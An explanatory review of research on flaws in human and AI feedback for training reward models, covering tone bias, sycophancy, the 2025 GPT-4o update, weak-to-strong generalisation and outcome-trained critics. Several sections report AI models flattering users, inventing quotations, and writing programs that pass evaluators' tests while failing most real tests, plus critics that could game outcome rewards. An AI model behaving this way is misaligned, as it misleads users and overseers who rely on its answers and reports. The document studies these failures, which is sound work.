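Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook errors. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

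| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of these three groups, the assertive answers had the most factual errors according to the researchers and the fewest according to the crowdworkers. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

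The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so 24.6% is roughly 14 answers. By a rough calculation, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones by about two standard errors. The evidence that crowdworkers missed most factual errors is stronger. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, since they earned £0.60 per pair at a median rate of over £13 an hour.

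Asking about each kind of error separately didn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Their low opinion of the whole answer seems to have affected how they judged each kind of error. Checklists filled in by people could have the same weakness.

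A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. In the experiment on tone, the quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. A critic trained on such ratings could predict them fairly well from an answer's tone, without checking facts.

### Labels that reward agreeing with the user

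Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even when it is inaccurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether human comparisons encourage it. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well each answer matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these descriptions. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

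Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

The same team tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Each of 266 prompts contained a misconception, and the reward model chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake. It preferred the agreeable answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time. The 95% figure may partly reflect a preference for detail, since the bare corrections gave no explanation.

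Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained corrections too, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was demanding because they couldn't look anything up and the researchers had selected each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The misconceptions were someone else's, so crowdworkers who chose the false answer probably did so because they found it convincing, not because it confirmed their own opinion.

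These mistakes matter more when a developer uses the critic to choose among many answers. For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 answers intended to agree with the user. The answer that Claude 2's reward model ranked highest supported the misconception about 75% of the time. An ideal critic that always preferred the truth would have chosen such an answer about 25% of the time.

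In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

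OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. It had made several changes at once and published no figures separating their effects, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

### How much of the preference for agreement is a mistake

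Sycophancy was still common in other models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 research on seven model families. When a user stated an incorrect belief, such as "I believe the answer is X", the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. But this doesn't show that human labels caused the sycophancy, and agreeing with a user is often correct.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. Their grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's view to explicitly endorsing it. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

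| Dataset and who made the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users comparing answers to their own prompts | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers in a pair were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right. This weakens the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter people. Sharma and colleagues also analysed comparisons from HH-RLHF. They tried to account for accuracy by treating truthfulness as a separate feature, but GPT-4 judged it and may sometimes have been wrong.

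Chatbot Arena is the most similar of the three to thumbs-up data, because the person who votes also wrote the prompt. Its users strongly preferred agreement even when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. Both results are consistent with OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. A language model classified the claims, although two other graders also found that people preferred more agreeable answers overall.

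AI judges can create the same pressure without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote pairs of rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than those trained to play them down. This shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy. It doesn't show that most do, because the researchers chose values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values changed sycophancy in both directions.

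### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

People can usually notice over-optimisation because they like the answers less. But if the critic has learned the weaknesses in people's judgment, they may like the answers more as the critic's score rises.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. A model either answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, or wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers used PPO to train small models to earn human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, paying them more for correct judgements. People had three minutes for a reading question and ten minutes for a program, which they could run.

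For the reading questions, the reward came from critics trained on human judgements, including a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a critic, so the researchers imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, people had typically written two or three simple tests. The policy therefore earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for that problem.

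Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved. People approved somewhat less than half of the wrong answers to reading questions before training and about two-thirds afterwards. For wrong programs, the figure rose from about 30% to nearly half. Developers who compared the models by human approval alone would have concluded that training had worked.

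The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. One model supported its answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations containing precise economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to believe the answer. The trained models' programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

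People spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models using the correct answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the size of the effect may be different today. The time limits were also short. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But ordinary annotators work quickly too, as the crowdworkers' pay in the study of assertiveness shows.

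Inspecting the policy's internal activity didn't reveal the problem either. A detector did little better than chance on these models, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### When a critic may know more than its labels show

Wen and colleagues already had the answers, so they could measure how often people were wrong. Mistakes are harder to detect when no one has the answers and the critic may be a better judge than its annotators. For example, a critic built on a large language model may have learned during pre-training how rivers carry salt to the sea. If annotators keep preferring the story about fish, the critic could learn to judge explanations by their accuracy or to predict what annotators believe, and predicting the annotators earns a better score in training.

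Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the annotators. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured how much of the difference the larger model recovered:

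$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak labeller}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak labeller}}$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger model reaches 75% with correct labels and 61.5% with weak labels, then the weak labels recover 10% of the gap.

The larger models almost always did better than the weaker models that labelled their training data. On standard language tasks, such as judging sentiment, the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. Critics trained to predict human preferences between ChatGPT's answers surpassed their labellers only slightly, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

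Burns and colleagues improved the results on other tasks. When the difference in model size was greatest, rewarding the larger model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, improved results in chess but not in predicting preferences.

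The experiment is an imperfect model of human annotation because small models and people may make different kinds of mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that people's mistakes may be especially easy for future models to imitate, since those models will know so much about human behaviour. For ChatGPT's answers, the "correct" labels were themselves human preferences, so the experiment shows how well a critic recovers people's preferences from worse labels, not whether it can discover a truth that people have missed.

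Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment with open models and six public preference datasets. In each of 12 cases, a model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters labelled the training data for one with 8 billion. The larger model's accuracy ranged from 3.1 percentage points below its labeller's to 4.9 points above, and was lower in three cases. With an added reward for confidence, the larger model was less accurate than its labeller in five cases.

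These gains are sometimes a much larger share of the gap than Burns and colleagues found, but the gap was sometimes tiny. In one case, a gain of 0.45 points was 173% of the gap, so the gap was only about a quarter of a point. Percentages of such small gaps are weak evidence of how well the method works.

The larger models also had difficulty with datasets they hadn't trained on. On the dataset they had trained on, they scored an average of 1.0 point below models of the same size trained on the original labels. On other datasets, they scored 6.4 points below the best achievable result, and using the original labels would have recovered only about 1.2 of those points. Annotation rules and answer styles vary between datasets, and a critic can learn these instead of general standards of quality.

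Le and colleagues reduced this effect by penalising changes in how the larger model represents answers internally. With the penalty, the larger model matched or beat its labeller in all 12 cases when tested on the same dataset, but in one case it was still 2.6 points worse than its labeller on a different dataset. Training on weak labels can produce a better judge than the labeller, but the gains so far are too small and uneven to make up for poor labels.

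### Giving annotators more help

A critic that points out faults while annotators work might improve the labels, but the evidence is mixed. Critiques helped annotators find hidden flaws in summaries in a study by Saunders and colleagues, but didn't help them judge solutions to competitive programming problems in a later OpenAI test. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping evaluators, apart from Saunders and colleagues' study, doesn't test the help on misleading errors. They didn't test such help on their own misleading models either.

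Showing annotators a critic's critiques makes their labels less independent of the critic. If the critic reports a fault that does not exist and the annotator accepts it, their agreement rate will rise even though both are wrong. Developers who use a critic to improve training labels therefore need a separate test set labelled by people who have not seen its critiques.

Experts can find faults that crowdworkers miss, but expertise isn't always enough to judge an answer correctly. Most of the people who judged answers to reading questions for Wen and colleagues were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and those who judged programs were experienced in Python. They still approved many wrong answers. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so time and access to evidence may matter as much as qualifications.

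Expert labels take too long to collect for every training example, so developers can have experts check only a random sample of the annotators' labels and the cases where the critic and the annotator disagree. These checks can reveal patterns of error, such as annotators approving confident answers that contain false claims, but they won't reveal mistakes that the experts also make.

### Rewarding a critic for what happens next

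For some tasks, developers can judge a critique by its effect on the answer instead of asking people to rate it. They give the critique to the model that wrote the answer, check whether the revised answer works, and reward the critic if it does.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming with a method called CTRL. The critic reads a problem $x$ and a program $y'$, then writes a critique $c$ with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model, which doesn't change during training, uses the critique to write a new program $y$. Training maximises

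$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y'),\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where $Q_\theta$ is the critic, $\pi$ is the model that revises the program, and $R(y)$ is 1 if the new program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Useful critiques were rare at first, so the team began by having a model write critiques from the results of running each program. They fine-tuned the critic on these critiques with the results removed, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding critiques that led to working programs. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, as percentages of the problems attempted.

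| How the program was revised | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.9% | – | – |
| The model criticised its own program | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| The same, after seeing test results | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Critic with supervised fine-tuning only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning, three rounds | 15.2% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

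After one round, the trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them. Much of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning came from breaking fewer correct programs. The critic was still poor at recognising wrong programs, with an F1 of 45% for that verdict. The success rates are also low in absolute terms, partly because the models are from 2024 or earlier.

Running code replaces an opinion about the program with a test result, but the tests still have to be good. A critic rewarded based on weak tests could fail in the same way as Wen and colleagues' programming model.

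Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, extended the idea to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Their method, Caddie, pauses an agent at a random point and has a 4-billion-parameter critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continues from that point 16 times, once with each piece of advice. The critic learns from which attempts succeed, so no one has to judge individual steps or pieces of advice.

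The critic raised the agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9% on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages, and from 23.8% to 49.7% on tasks in a simulated household. Advice from Kimi K3, a much larger model without this training, raised those rates to only 29.1% and 30.2%. When the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of using supplied passages, its success rate was 21.1% with the trained critic, not clearly better than the 19.2% with Kimi K3.

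The advice also helped larger agents that the critic had never worked with, raising success by 9 to 13 points with supplied passages but by only 1 to 6 points with Wikipedia. But on a set of web research questions, one trained critic lowered a 27-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. Advice that helps with one agent or task can therefore be unhelpful with another.

A good outcome also doesn't show that the critique was accurate. Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge that on short tasks, a critic may learn to solve the problem itself and tell the agent to copy the solution. The critic would then earn the full reward without identifying what was wrong with the agent's work. A developer who wants a critic to explain faults would still have to check its explanations separately.

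### Instructions with no outcome to check

An outcome can replace human opinions only if someone can define it in advance and measure it soon enough to use in training. Many instructions have no such outcome, or have one that covers only part of what the user wants.

| Instruction | What an outcome can settle | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program to sort customer records | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover enough cases and the code is easy to maintain |
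| Rebook a flight under an airline's rules | Whether the booking is correct | Whether the agent was clear and polite |
| Explain why the sea is salty to a ten-year-old | The number of sentences and whether the last one is a question | Which details to include and how to phrase them |
| Advise someone on whether to leave their job | Nothing within a useful time | Which risks and values matter most to this person |
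| Write a condolence letter | Nothing | Whether the letter is sincere and suits the relationship |

Developers could sometimes create an outcome to measure. For the question about the sea, they could have children read each explanation and then answer questions about it. This would test understanding more directly than asking an adult which answer seems clearer, but it would be far too slow to do for every answer in training.

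For advice and personal writing, the easiest outcome to measure is the user's reaction, such as a thumbs-up or continued use of the product, which is another form of approval. A person who receives flattering advice to leave their job may rate it highly that day, but the rating will not reflect what happened a year later, and neither will a critic trained on it.
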